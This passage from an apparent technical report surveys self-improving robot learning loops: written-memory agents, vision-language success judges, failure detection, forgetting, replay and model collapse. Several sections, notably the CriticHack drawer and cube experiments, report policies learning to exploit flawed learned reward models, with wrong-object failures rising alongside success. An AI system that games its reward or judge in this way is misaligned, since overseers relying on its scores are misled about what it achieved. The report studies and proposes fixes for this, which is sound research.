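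The team tried this in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village that SIMA 2 had never trained on. They began with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 succeeded on less than a quarter of them at first and on all of them after several rounds. By then, its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for hours.

The same scoring model supplied both the training signal and these results, so they can't show whether the agent played better or learned behaviour that the model overrates. A second experiment is more convincing because its outcome can be judged without the scoring model. The task-proposing model set practice tasks for SIMA 2 that focused on its weaknesses, such as using the game's unfamiliar crafting menu. A person then gave the agent instructions for advancing through the game. It got much further than the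 original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

SIMA 2 also practised in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind. After it practised finding its way to things in cities, its scores improved on most tasks in natural landscapes. This is a form of imagined practice, and Gemini again did the scoring. But the agent hadn't practised in the test scenes, so the result is some evidence that it learned more than the layout of particular places.

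### Lessons kept as text

Retraining a general model to act can damage its other abilities. After training on games, SIMA 2 scored 15% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics benchmark and 20% lower on a science one. An agent can avoid this by leaving the network's weights unchanged and storing what it learns as text. PhysMem stored rules for a planner, while separate software moved the robot. As Dong and colleagues recount, evaluations in 2026 then showed that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 could issue low-level robot commands themselves, so written lessons could now cover the movements too.

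Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, tested this with a system called SimplEvo. GPT-6 Astra receives camera images and the robot's joint readings, and it replies with up to six positions for the arms and grippers to move to. It also reads two documents that it wrote earlier. The *task memory* lists the stages of the task and describes the finished state, based on one human demonstration. The *working memory* contains lessons from the model's own attempts. After each training attempt, the model F rewrites it:

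M(k) = F[M(k−1), record of attempt k, outcome of attempt k]

The working memory M holds at most 32 kilobytes, so the model has to select what to keep. Because it can replace the whole text, it can also remove advice that turned out to be wrong. A typical memory covers how to carry out the task, how to tell that a step is complete, and how to recover from mistakes, with examples of commands and their results. The model is instructed to treat recorded coordinates as evidence from one scene, not as commands to repeat.

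The model gets up to 15 training attempts per task, after which the memory stays fixed. The main test was EBench, which has 510 simulated scenes covering 26 tasks for a two-armed mobile robot. Success rose from 46.7% to 81.7%, while the best policy trained specifically for the benchmark reached 61.4%. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with and without the working memory. Both versions had the task memory, so the difference comes from the model's own attempts.

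| Test scenes | Without working memory | With working memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 26 tasks | 46.7% | 81.7% |
| High-precision tasks | 11.3% | 82.5% |
| Long tasks | 27.3% | 76.3% |
| Familiar layouts (15 tasks) | 73.8% | 83.1% |
| New layouts (same 15 tasks) | 63.1% | 87.5% |

Seven of the 26 tasks use the same arrangement of objects in training and testing, so the model may benefit from remembering where things are. The other 19 also vary the layout, so they better test whether the lessons generalise. In a direct comparison on the last five test scenes of each of these 19 tasks, the working memory raised success from 67.4% to 85.3%. This gain is about half the overall one, but still large for 15 attempts.

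The results on new layouts are more direct evidence of robustness. Without the working memory, success was almost 11 percentage points lower on new layouts than on familiar ones, but with it, success was slightly higher on the new ones. The model mostly did not repeat stored positions. In a typical attempt, only 11% of its movements ended within a centimetre of one. The tests changed the surroundings but not the robot's body, and the memory stayed fixed, so they measured how well the robot handled new surroundings without further learning.

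Written lessons help most when the model controls the movements they describe. On four high-precision tasks, the working memory raised successes from 6 to 19 in 40 attempts when GPT-6 Astra issued the commands itself. When it could only call π0.5 to carry out the movements, successes rose from 9 to 10. In the second case, the model can learn when to call π0.5, but its notes cannot change how π0.5 grips a peg.

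Weaker models can use the same notes. On 130 test scenes, reading GPT-6 Astra's working memory raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate from 23.8% to 53.8% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 0.8% to 13.1%. DeepSeek's model gained less partly because the notes left out one of GPT-6 Astra's habits. When lifting an object, GPT-6 Astra nearly always commanded the gripper to close completely, which made it squeeze the object. DeepSeek's model often set the gripper to the object's width and so failed to hold it firmly.

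Yao and colleagues don't test a lesson before storing it, although PhysMem did better when it checked its rules first. They cite studies in which this kind of self-revision did not consistently beat using the same amount of computing on the test itself. SimplEvo used about a third as many tokens (the units of text and image data a model processes) per successful test as GPT-6 Astra did without the working memory, but that figure excludes the tokens used in training attempts.

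All these tests took place in simulation, and each attempt used millions of tokens. The simulator paused while the model was reasoning, but a physical robot's surroundings would not. The benchmarks also ended an attempt automatically when the robot completed the task, so the model didn't have to detect success itself. The model still learned reasonably well without receiving the outcomes of its training attempts. On eight tasks, its success rate during training was 65.0%, compared with 73.8% when it received them.

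## Judging whether an attempt succeeded

Outside a simulator, mistakes in judging attempts end up in the training data. If a success detector accepts a failed attempt, the policy learns to imitate the failure. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) calls such an attempt a *false success*.

Suppose the block-pushing arm's detector accepts 95% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones. If the policy succeeds 20% of the time, 100 attempts produce 19 accepted successes and 8 accepted failures, so about 30% of the accepted data shows failures. At a success rate of 80%, the counts are 76 and 2, and the share falls to about 3%. But the detector may no longer catch 90% of failures by then, because those that remain may be harder to recognise. If half of them pass, there are 10 accepted failures, and the share is about 12%. In general, if *s* is the policy's success rate, and the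 detector accepts a share *a* of successes and a share *f* of failures:

share of failures in accepted data = (1 − s)f / [(1 − s)f + sa]

If each new policy exactly reproduces the mix of attempts accepted in the previous round, the ratio of successes to failures grows by a factor of a/f per round, which is 9.5 in this example. Starting from 20%, the success rate would reach 70% after one round and 96% after two, so random detector errors would slow the loop but not stop it.

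The loop stops improving if the detector accepts some failures as often as successes. Suppose 5% of the first policy's attempts push the wrong block to the target, and the detector accepts 95% of these, the same rate as for correct pushes. Imitation removes the other failures, but there is still one wrong-block push for every four correct ones. True success levels off at 80%, while wrong-block pushes rise from 5% to 20% and the detector accepts 95% of all attempts. A loop that learns only from the detector's verdicts cannot correct this, because nothing in its data distinguishes the right block from the wrong one.

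### Kinds of judge

People supplied the outcome labels for RECAP and several other systems in this report. The main drawback is the time this takes. If one training run uses 5,000 attempts and a person needs ten seconds to judge each, labelling takes about 14 hours.

Sensors are much cheaper per attempt, but each measures only one thing. A force sensor may detect that a peg has reached the end of its socket but not whether it is the right peg. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* found that joint readings could expose false successes in simulation, but the signal was a velocity difference of about one part in a thousand, too small for a real robot's sensors to resolve.

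Task code works well in a simulator, where a program can check that a cube lies still on the floor of a tray and that the gripper has let go. A real robot has to estimate those facts from its camera images. Language models can also write the code. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes Eureka, in which a language model writes a reward program and revises it based on the training results. However, testing each reward program requires training a whole policy.

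Vision-language models can judge an attempt from its images without any special code. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) compared 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on precise contact. The model whose reasoning the team examined tended to judge an attempt successful when the evidence was ambiguous. For a loop that imitates accepted attempts, accepting a failure is more harmful than rejecting a success.

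A judge can do much better on a familiar robot. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned a model on 52,598 attempts and reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new attempts by one type of low-cost arm. Computing a thousand verdicts cost about 19 cents. But Navasardyan and colleagues found that specialised judges transfer poorly. One of them, Guardian, scored 0.85 on a set of failures released by its own developers but 0.63 on average.

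The *FailBench* panel left out the strongest models of 2026, which may do better. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included two of them, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in a test with still images of a robot placing a cube. Each model was also asked separately whether the gripper still held the cube. If it did, the attempt had always failed. These two models' answers to that question had almost no bearing on their verdicts about whether the attempt had succeeded.

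Learned progress models, such as the steps-to-go estimate in Ghasemipour and colleagues' system, score every moment of an attempt. A prominent recent example is Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which is built on a small open vision-language model. Given an instruction and eight frames of video, it estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and the probability that it is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the task done better.

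The comparison lets Robometer learn from failures. In a successful demonstration of *T* frames, the progress target for frame *t* can be *t*/*T*. A failed attempt has no such obvious targets because its progress may rise and fall, but it is still clearly worse than a success. Other training pairs contrast the right task with a different one, or a normal video with a copy that runs partly backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work. The training data contains over a million recordings from people and 21 types of robot.

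Liang and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in unfamiliar scenes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Training on progress alone gave 0.31, adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. On one real task, a π0 policy that practised with Robometer's rewards improved from 20% to 85%. With an earlier reward model, RoboReward, the policy reached only 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

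### Success and failure can rise together

Robometer had a similar weakness. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Some training runs used Robometer's score as the reward, and others used the true outcome from the simulator. The team then ran three policies from each group on a real arm, without further training.

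| Reward | Success, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| True outcome | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

In the simulator, training against Robometer raised success and wrong-drawer failures by about the same amount, while training against the true outcome raised almost only success. RoboReward had the same effect as Robometer. On the real arm, the 14-point gap in wrong-drawer failures is in the same direction, but its size is uncertain because each figure comes from 120 attempts. Someone tracking only the success rate would have missed the rise in wrong-drawer failures and concluded that the training worked.

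Testing Robometer's accuracy beforehand would not have revealed the problem either. If one picks a success and a failure at random from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gives the success the higher score 85% of the time. For a success and a wrong-drawer failure, the figure is only 54%, close to a coin toss. The overall figure hides this because wrong-drawer attempts make up just 17% of the failures:

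0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Luo and colleagues explain this with VLAW's formula, using the judge's score in place of the advantage. If the new policy stays close to the old one, an outcome becomes more common when its average score is higher than the average for the attempts it competes with. The starting policy's successes averaged 0.64, its wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all its attempts together 0.32. Most failures achieved little and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Wrong-drawer failures became more common because Robometer scored them well above attempts that opened nothing, even though it scored them slightly below successes.

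The same reasoning led to correct predictions on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so the main alternative to stacking the decoy was stacking the target. The team used the scores of the starting policy's attempts to predict that Robometer would favour the decoy in one of three arrangements. Training raised the rate of decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

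They also found a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, the software puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting place, re-renders the images and has Robometer score them. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looks as if nothing happened. With this reward, success in the simulator rose to 31% and wrong-drawer failures rose only to 16%, nearly the same as when the reward came from the true outcome. A simpler rule that gave no reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moved did not work, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

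### Failures that change as the policy improves

CriticHack's policies learned from a flawed reward, but a judge can also become less reliable when the policy learns only from true outcomes. Guan and colleagues showed this with a simulated arm that had to place a cube in a tray. In some failures, which they called hovers, the gripper ended the attempt still holding the cube above the tray's floor. A vision-language model judged the final image from a low front camera. The policy trained only on attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, so the judge had no influence on training.

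| Average over 20 runs | Untrained | Trained on true successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers, as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The judge had not changed, but training had increased the proportion of low hovers, in which the robot held the cube below the tray's rim and the rim hid the gap beneath the cube. Guan and colleagues call this change *coverage shift*. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

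Coverage shift did not make the data dirtier in this experiment, since accepted hovers still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts. But the detector would be less useful for removing the last failures or warning an operator about them. The example at the start of this section assumes more failures than remained here. The experiment is also narrow, because the arm followed a script with a few adjustable settings and used the same height settings whether or not it released the cube. Learning to place cubes lower may therefore have made the arm hover lower too, which need not happen with a neural network.

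In another set of experiments, the team used the judges' verdicts to choose the training data, across eight combinations of judge, task and camera. Choosing by the true outcome instead gave a final success rate of 97.0%. When the team added random errors to the true labels, at the error rates measured for the judges, success was still between 94.6% and 96.4%. With the judges' verdicts, it ranged from 75.6% to 96.4%.

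A later experiment tested more directly whether the pattern of errors matters. In each round, Guan and colleagues shuffled the judge's verdicts among the successes and, separately, among the failures, so the number of errors in the batch stayed the same. Shuffling raised final success from 75.8% to 92.8% in the worst of the eight settings. The unshuffled judge had kept accepting attempts that left cubes on the table behind the tray, so the policy kept leaving them there. In four settings, the policy clearly failed more often with the judge's original errors than with shuffled ones. Results in the other four were inconclusive.

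These results support the simple model of random and systematic errors. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) found something similar for a different use of success detectors, in which a planner waits until a step is judged successful before giving the robot the next one. Random errors at a rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of success did far more damage than false reports of failure. The paper warns, however, that a real detector may repeat the same mistake from one moment to the next.

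The types of failure can also change. In *RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra examines a VLA's failed attempts in simulation and groups them into recurring types. For each type, it writes one program to recognise the failure and another to recover from it. The VLA then trains on the successful recoveries. The table gives the share of failed attempts that the recognition programs assigned to the correct type.

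| Benchmark | Original policy, first programs | Improved policy, same programs | Improved policy, revised programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 97% | 54% | 96% |
| RoboTwin | 94% | 60% | 93% |
| RoboCasa | 94% | 72% | 94% |

The drop occurred because the improved policy failed in ways that the first programs did not cover. In a meat-canning task, for example, it took the jar out of the cabinet more reliably and so reached later steps, where it failed in new ways. Hidden gaps and bad camera angles cannot explain the drop, because the programs read exact object positions from the simulator.

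In RoboCoEvo, the simulator decides whether an attempt succeeded, and the programs diagnose the failures. The result shows how quickly a description of a policy's failures can go out of date. After two rounds with revised programs, success rose from 79% to 93% on RoboTwin and from 23% to 34% on the much harder BEHAVIOR-1K. Revising the programs takes considerable computing. Qi and colleagues report that one round on a single BEHAVIOR-1K task took 261 million tokens for the agent and 36 hours of processor time for the simulator.

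### Training the judge on failures

Most robot recordings show successes, so an obvious way to improve the judge is to train it on more failures. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) compared four ways of obtaining them. The slowest was to guide the arm through a failure by hand, put the objects back and replay the movement for the camera. Recording a policy's own attempts took roughly half as long. Filming a person failing at the task needed no robot. The fourth way was to use a simulated copy of the scene. Once someone had built it, a program could generate and label further failures with almost no extra effort.

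The researchers adapted Robometer with five or ten examples per task from each source, then used it to train π0 on three real tasks. Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73% with the adapted versions. Hand-guided failures gave the best result, but the sources that took less effort to collect were close behind. The original Robometer did particularly badly on cup stacking, where training with it cut success from 45% to 5%. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and it scored the task as about half finished before the robot had touched anything.

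A person still labelled the final outcome of every attempt in this training, so the experiment shows that a few failures can improve the progress score, but not that they can replace human judgment. More data did not always help. With 20 of the policy's own attempts per task instead of 10, Robometer ranked attempts worse than with no adaptation, although longer training may have contributed. Tests on recorded attempts identified the version that failed at cup stacking, but did not reliably rank the others by how well they would train a policy.

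### Refitting the judge each round

A fixed set of failures goes out of date if the policy keeps failing in new ways. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore updates its judge with new attempts in every round. The judge estimates the probability that an attempt will eventually succeed. At the end of an attempt, its training target is the outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure. At earlier moments, the target is the judge's own estimate one step later. This works because a correct probability equals the average of the values it may take next, weighted by their likelihood. For example, if the robot's chance of success is equally likely to become 0.9 or 0.3 at the next step, it must be 0.6 now.

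The team tested two real tasks, with 50 new attempts per round:

| Task | Starting policy | Judge trained once | Judge refitted each round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carrot from a moving conveyor to a plate | 32 of 50 | 36 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| One shuttlecock onto another | 30 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 43 of 50 |

Both judges trained on the same number of attempts, so the extra ten successes in 100 can't be due to more data. But the refitted system also updated its policy in two steps instead of one, which may account for part of the difference. The main drawback is that every new attempt needs a true outcome label.

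If the judge supplies those labels itself, refitting can reinforce its errors. Suppose it labels a push with the wrong block a success. That attempt enters the data, the policy learns to repeat it, and the next version of the judge trains on more examples of the same mistake. The two models increasingly agree, although neither has been trained on any evidence about which block was right.

Correct labels don't always solve the problem, because the policy and the judge may use the same images. If the tray's rim hides the gap under a cube, a cube held just above the tray looks the same as one resting in it, however many examples the judge trains on. The training data also comes from the current policy, so it may contain few examples of a failure that returns later.

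Adding a second model as a judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. Navasardyan and colleagues found that most pairs of judges in *FailBench* made fairly different errors, yet a majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best judge alone. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. Voting requires running three judges instead of one, and it adds no new evidence about contact.

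### Independent evidence and human audits

Giving the judge new evidence can help much more. Guan and colleagues added a second camera view and accepted an attempt only if the judge approved both images. In the worst of their eight settings, final success rose from 75.6% to 94.0%. This required another camera and a second query for each attempt that passed the first query. For tasks that depend on contact, force or sound may be more informative than another image. Four of the sources in *FailBench* include such recordings, but the benchmark doesn't use them.

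Making the judge stricter is easier but risky. In one setting, Guan and colleagues raised the acceptance threshold so far that only about a third of the successes in a test set passed. The policy's final success rate fell from 91.4% to 72.8% because it lost many of the attempts it should have learned from.

Human audits can find errors that the judge and policy share. Luo and colleagues propose doing one before training starts. A person sorts the starting policy's attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and they compare the judge's average scores for each group. In their experiments, this took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a full training run. They used the results to predict correctly whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine cases they studied, and made seven of those predictions before training. But someone has to think of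 the failure type first, and the audit covers only the starting policy.

Later audits need more attempts because failures become rarer. To find 20 hovers in the tray experiment, an auditor would have to check about 125 attempts by the untrained policy but more than 1,100 by the trained one. Checking only rejected attempts would save time but miss the hovers the judge accepted, which matter most.

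## Forgetting and drift over many rounds

Even with a perfect judge, a self-improvement loop can lose its first-round gains over ten rounds. Training on new data may overwrite old skills, or the network may keep its skills but become worse at learning new ones. If an agent trains on data that its own models generated, each round carries over the previous round's errors and adds more. And if it treats its own actions as evidence about the world, it becomes more confident in a guess each time it acts on that guess. Each of these problems can cause *drift*, a gradual loss of accuracy or ability, but they have different remedies.

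### Forgetting old skills

Suppose the block-pushing policy sets the strength of each push by the rule *strength = a + b × weight*. Practice with 1 kg blocks has left it with a = 5 and b = 5, which gives the correct strength of 10. The next round contains only 2 kg blocks, which need a strength of 20, but the rule gives 15. Ordinary training changes *a* and *b* in proportion to their effect on the output, which raises *a* to 6 and *b* to 7. Heavy blocks now get a push of 20, but light ones get 13 instead of 10. Training on a mixture of weights would find a = 0 and b = 10, which work for both, but training on heavy blocks alone stops once the rule is correct for them.

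Neural networks share many more numbers between tasks, so the damage can be much worse. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) measured this damage by training two VLAs on demonstrations of ten simulated tasks, one task after another. In one group of tasks, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points for π0 and 75 for GR00T N1.5 as the models trained on later ones. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks hardly helped.

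*Replay*, which mixes stored data from earlier tasks into the new training data, almost eliminated forgetting when the team kept 20% of the old data. With 2%, the VLAs lost 10 to 20 points on average, and small policies trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. The VLAs also relearned forgotten tasks within a few training steps, so much of the knowledge must have survived. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also found severe forgetting with demonstrations from real robots, and replay helped there too.

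A world model can forget rare events in the same way, and a better policy makes this more likely. Suppose a block falls off the table in 50 of the first 1,000 attempts, but only once per 1,000 attempts after that. If the system stores only the latest 1,000 attempts, the world model soon has a single fall to learn from. If the system stores everything, the model has 59 after ten rounds of 1,000 attempts. Those falls are only 0.6% of the data, so the system may also need to replay them more often than ordinary pushes.

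### Why practice may cause less forgetting

Most loops train on the robot's own attempts, which seems to preserve old skills better than training on demonstrations does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned language models on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a VLA on picking up a can in simulation. Among models equally good at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained on fixed examples lost considerably more.

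Their explanation depends on how far the new policy π moves from the old policy π₀, which they measure by the *KL divergence* on the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(a) × ln[π₀(a) / π(a)]

Suppose the old policy pushes a block from behind 60% of the time, from the left 20% and from the right 20%. With a new block, pushes from the right fail. Reinforcement learning rewards both pushes that work, so the policy might end up at 74% from behind, 25% from the left and 1% from the right. A person who always pushes from the left might instead teach it to push from the left 98% of the time, from behind 1% and from the right 1%. Both policies succeed 99% of the time, but the divergence is about 0.43 for the first and 2.7 for the second.

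In a small image-classification experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, a single curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. In their language models, it accounted for 71%. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so limiting forgetting doesn't require a reward. The benefit comes from sampling actions from the current policy, because training then mostly shifts probability among actions the policy already takes. Imitating successes sampled from the current policy should have a similar advantage. *VLA-OPD* (2026) found that a VLA also largely kept its other skills when a teacher guided it on its own attempts.

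Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found a striking difference in a VLA that learned simulated tasks one after another without replay. With reinforcement learning, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of only 0.3 percentage points. With supervised training, it fell by 78.7. Their method also used *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a correction from two thin matrices:

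W = W₀ + BA

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-32 LoRA correction has about 262,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. Without LoRA, performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 40.9 points. But that policy's success rate fell from 57% to 7%, so the training had probably become unstable as well.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always protect old skills. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that the Minecraft agent VPT collapsed after some early progress when its developers removed a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found substantial forgetting in vision-language models that learned five dissimilar tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They argue that the divergence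 has to stay small on the *old* task. For an answer of *H* tokens:

loss of success on the old task ≤ √(H/2 × average KL per token on the old task)

With 200 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0001 per token limits the loss to 10 percentage points. The divergence on the new task is a good substitute only if the two tasks are similar. Hu and colleagues used only tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, so their result may not hold for a robot that goes from pushing blocks to folding laundry.

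### The policy can forget what the world model remembers

Replay may protect the world model without protecting the policy. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 on four small grid worlds in turn and kept all the data. In each of three runs, the policy's score on the second task ended between 0.25 and 0.51, below the 0.6 needed to pass. Yet the world model was still as good at distinguishing success from failure on that task as when the agent first learned it.

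Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore the skill using only imagined attempts. Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning failed in all three runs, but imitating the best quarter of the imagined attempts succeeded in all three. Rehearsing old tasks this way throughout training preserved all four skills, and later all eight in a longer sequence. It also preserved the second task better than imitating stored real successes, with a score of 0.82 against 0.68. The agent was small and its worlds were very simple, but the experiment shows where the loss occurred more precisely than a falling success rate could.

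In *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a robot model that generates both a video of what should happen next and the actions to bring it about. After learning other tasks, the model still generated plausible videos of the old ones, but its actions failed. A team that checked only the videos would miss the forgetting.

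### Networks that stop learning

Besides forgetting old tasks, a network trained on many tasks in sequence can become worse at learning new ones, which is called *loss of plasticity*. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trained a network to tell apart two classes of image, then another two, and so on for 2,000 tasks. Its accuracy reached 89% on early tasks but fell to 77% by the last, about the level of a linear model. Over time, more of the network's units became inactive and its weights grew. Continually resetting a small number of the least useful units to new random values kept the network able to learn.

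Heavy training on early data can cause a similar problem. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The agent collected 100 steps of experience, and its networks were then updated 100,000 times on those steps. It never recovered, even after collecting far more data. But a new agent learned well from the data the first had collected, so the fault lay in the first agent's network.

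Their remedy was to reset part or all of the network periodically and retrain it on the stored data. In loops with a world model, the effect depends on which network is reset. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that resetting the policy and value networks helped MBPO on some tasks. *The Primacy Bias in Model-based RL* (Qiao, Lyu and Li, 2023) found that resetting the agent hurt performance in its experiments, while resetting the world model helped.

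Large pretrained policies may be less vulnerable. In the three settings where the gap was largest, the VLA that Hu and colleagues trained task by task ended about 5 percentage points behind one trained on all the tasks together. Doubling the practice on the weakest task closed the gap, so the network could still learn. It also retained its skills well through a sequence of 30 tasks, but that is a short test compared with Dohare and colleagues' 2,000 tasks, or with years of work in a home.

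### Learning from generated data

Suppose a model represents a quantity, such as where the arm's tip touches a block, by a normal distribution. It draws 100 samples from the distribution, fits a new distribution to them, throws the samples away and repeats. The average squared distance of 100 samples from their own mean is, on average, 1% smaller than the true variance. After 100 generations, the expected share of the original variance that remains is:

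0.99^100 ≈ 37%

A typical run keeps even less, about 13%, because a few runs with unusually large variances pull up the average. The rare values disappear first. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) found the same progression, which it called *model collapse*, in language models trained on text from their predecessors.

Much less variance is lost if the system keeps the original 100 samples and adds each new set to them. In generation *k*, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/(100k²), so about 98% remains after 100 generations. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar result for linear regression. The error grew steadily when each generation's data replaced the last, but stayed within a fixed limit when data accumulated. The drawback is that the data set keeps growing,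 and by the end of the example each fit uses about 10,000 samples instead of 100.

Training on a robot's real attempts doesn't cause this kind of collapse in its world model. If a block slides 7 cm, the camera records 7 cm, whatever the model predicted. The risk comes from imagined outcomes and from success labels given by a judge that may be out of date, because the agent's own models produce both. The policy also chooses the actions, and their range can shrink even if every recorded outcome is true.

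For example, suppose the point where an arm touches a block varies with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the chance of success falls off from the centre along a bell curve of the same width. If each policy exactly imitates the last one's successes, the standard deviation falls to 1 cm after three rounds and 0.67 cm after eight. Now suppose a load on one side of the block moves the best point of contact 3 cm toward that side. The first policy would have reached at least that far about one time in 15. The policy after eight rounds does so about three times in a million, so it's unlikely to find the new point by practice.

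The robot model that Fang and colleagues studied shows how costly errors in imagined data can be. They had it generate its own replay data for each task it had learned. After it had learned every task in a sequence, average success in simulation was:

| Replay data | Success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.5% |
| Generated attempts, unchecked | 70.4% |
| Generated attempts, checked | 92.7% |
| Real demonstrations | 94.6% |

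The unchecked attempts had two main faults. The model kept generating pointless movements after it had finished a task, and its actions gradually stopped matching its images. To correct the first fault, a vision-language model cut each video where the task ended and discarded failed attempts. For the second, a simulated robot carried out the generated actions, and software compared its motion with the video. This check adds independent knowledge of the robot's shape, but the simulator contains no other objects, so it can't show whether a block would have moved as it does in the video.

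The team also generated the data for each task only once, right after the model learned it, so they avoided making copies of copies, which causes the collapse in the normal-distribution example. Rehearsal may also require less accuracy than learning something new. *Dream to Remember* (2026) found that a world model too inaccurate to improve a policy could still help the policy retain earlier tasks.

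### Treating actions as evidence

An agent can also mislead itself within a single attempt. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analysed sequence models, which predict the next item from everything before it. Such a model may learn from people who knew something it cannot observe. When it later acts by itself, it may treat its own actions as if one of those people had chosen them.

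Suppose half the blocks are heavy, and the demonstrators could read their weights on labels that the robot's camera can't see. They pushed heavy blocks hard and light ones gently 90% of the time, so 90% of the hard pushes in the recordings were on heavy blocks. If the robot happens to push a block hard, its model estimates a 90% chance that the block is heavy, although the robot's choice had nothing to do with the weight. This makes another hard push likely, and after a second one the estimate rises to almost 99%.

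Observation can correct the mistake, but only slowly. Suppose the first hard push sends the block too far, which happens with 80% of light blocks and 20% of heavy ones. The chance that the block is heavy should now be 20%, but the model's estimate, which started at 90%, falls only to 69%.

The remedy is to treat the agent's own action as an intervention, like repainting a block in the earlier example about causal models. The agent then updates its estimate of the block's weight only from how the block moves, not from how hard it chose to push. A world model trained on all of the robot's own attempts can learn this, because only half of the robot's hard pushes are on heavy blocks. But keeping only the successes can bring the false connection back. If hard pushes succeed mostly with heavy blocks, the two will again occur together in the selected data, and a policy that imitates this data may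 keep inferring a block's weight from its own push.

### Several rounds on real robots

To avoid drift, RECAP restarts both the policy and the value function from the pretrained model in every round. Amin and colleagues thought that continuing from the latest version might also work, but their main results don't compare the two approaches. Restarting discards any damage that has built up in the weights, but it doesn't remove wrong labels or widen a narrow range of actions, because those problems are in the data.

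RECAP's box-assembly throughput dipped after the first round before it doubled, though its success rate showed no such dip. One round can therefore be a poor guide to the next. Amin and colleagues attribute the delayed improvement to the amount of data that such a long task requires.

Two rounds are too few to show whether drift would eventually occur, and most of the robot studies described so far stop at two or three.

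### Testing a change before keeping it

A team can test each new version and keep it only if it is better than the old one, instead of trying to prevent every kind of drift. Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scale and Selection*, with GPT-5.6 Sol controlling a simulated robot arm. Between rounds, a second copy of the model read records of the attempts and proposed one change to the prompts, tools or control rules. The weights of both copies stayed fixed.

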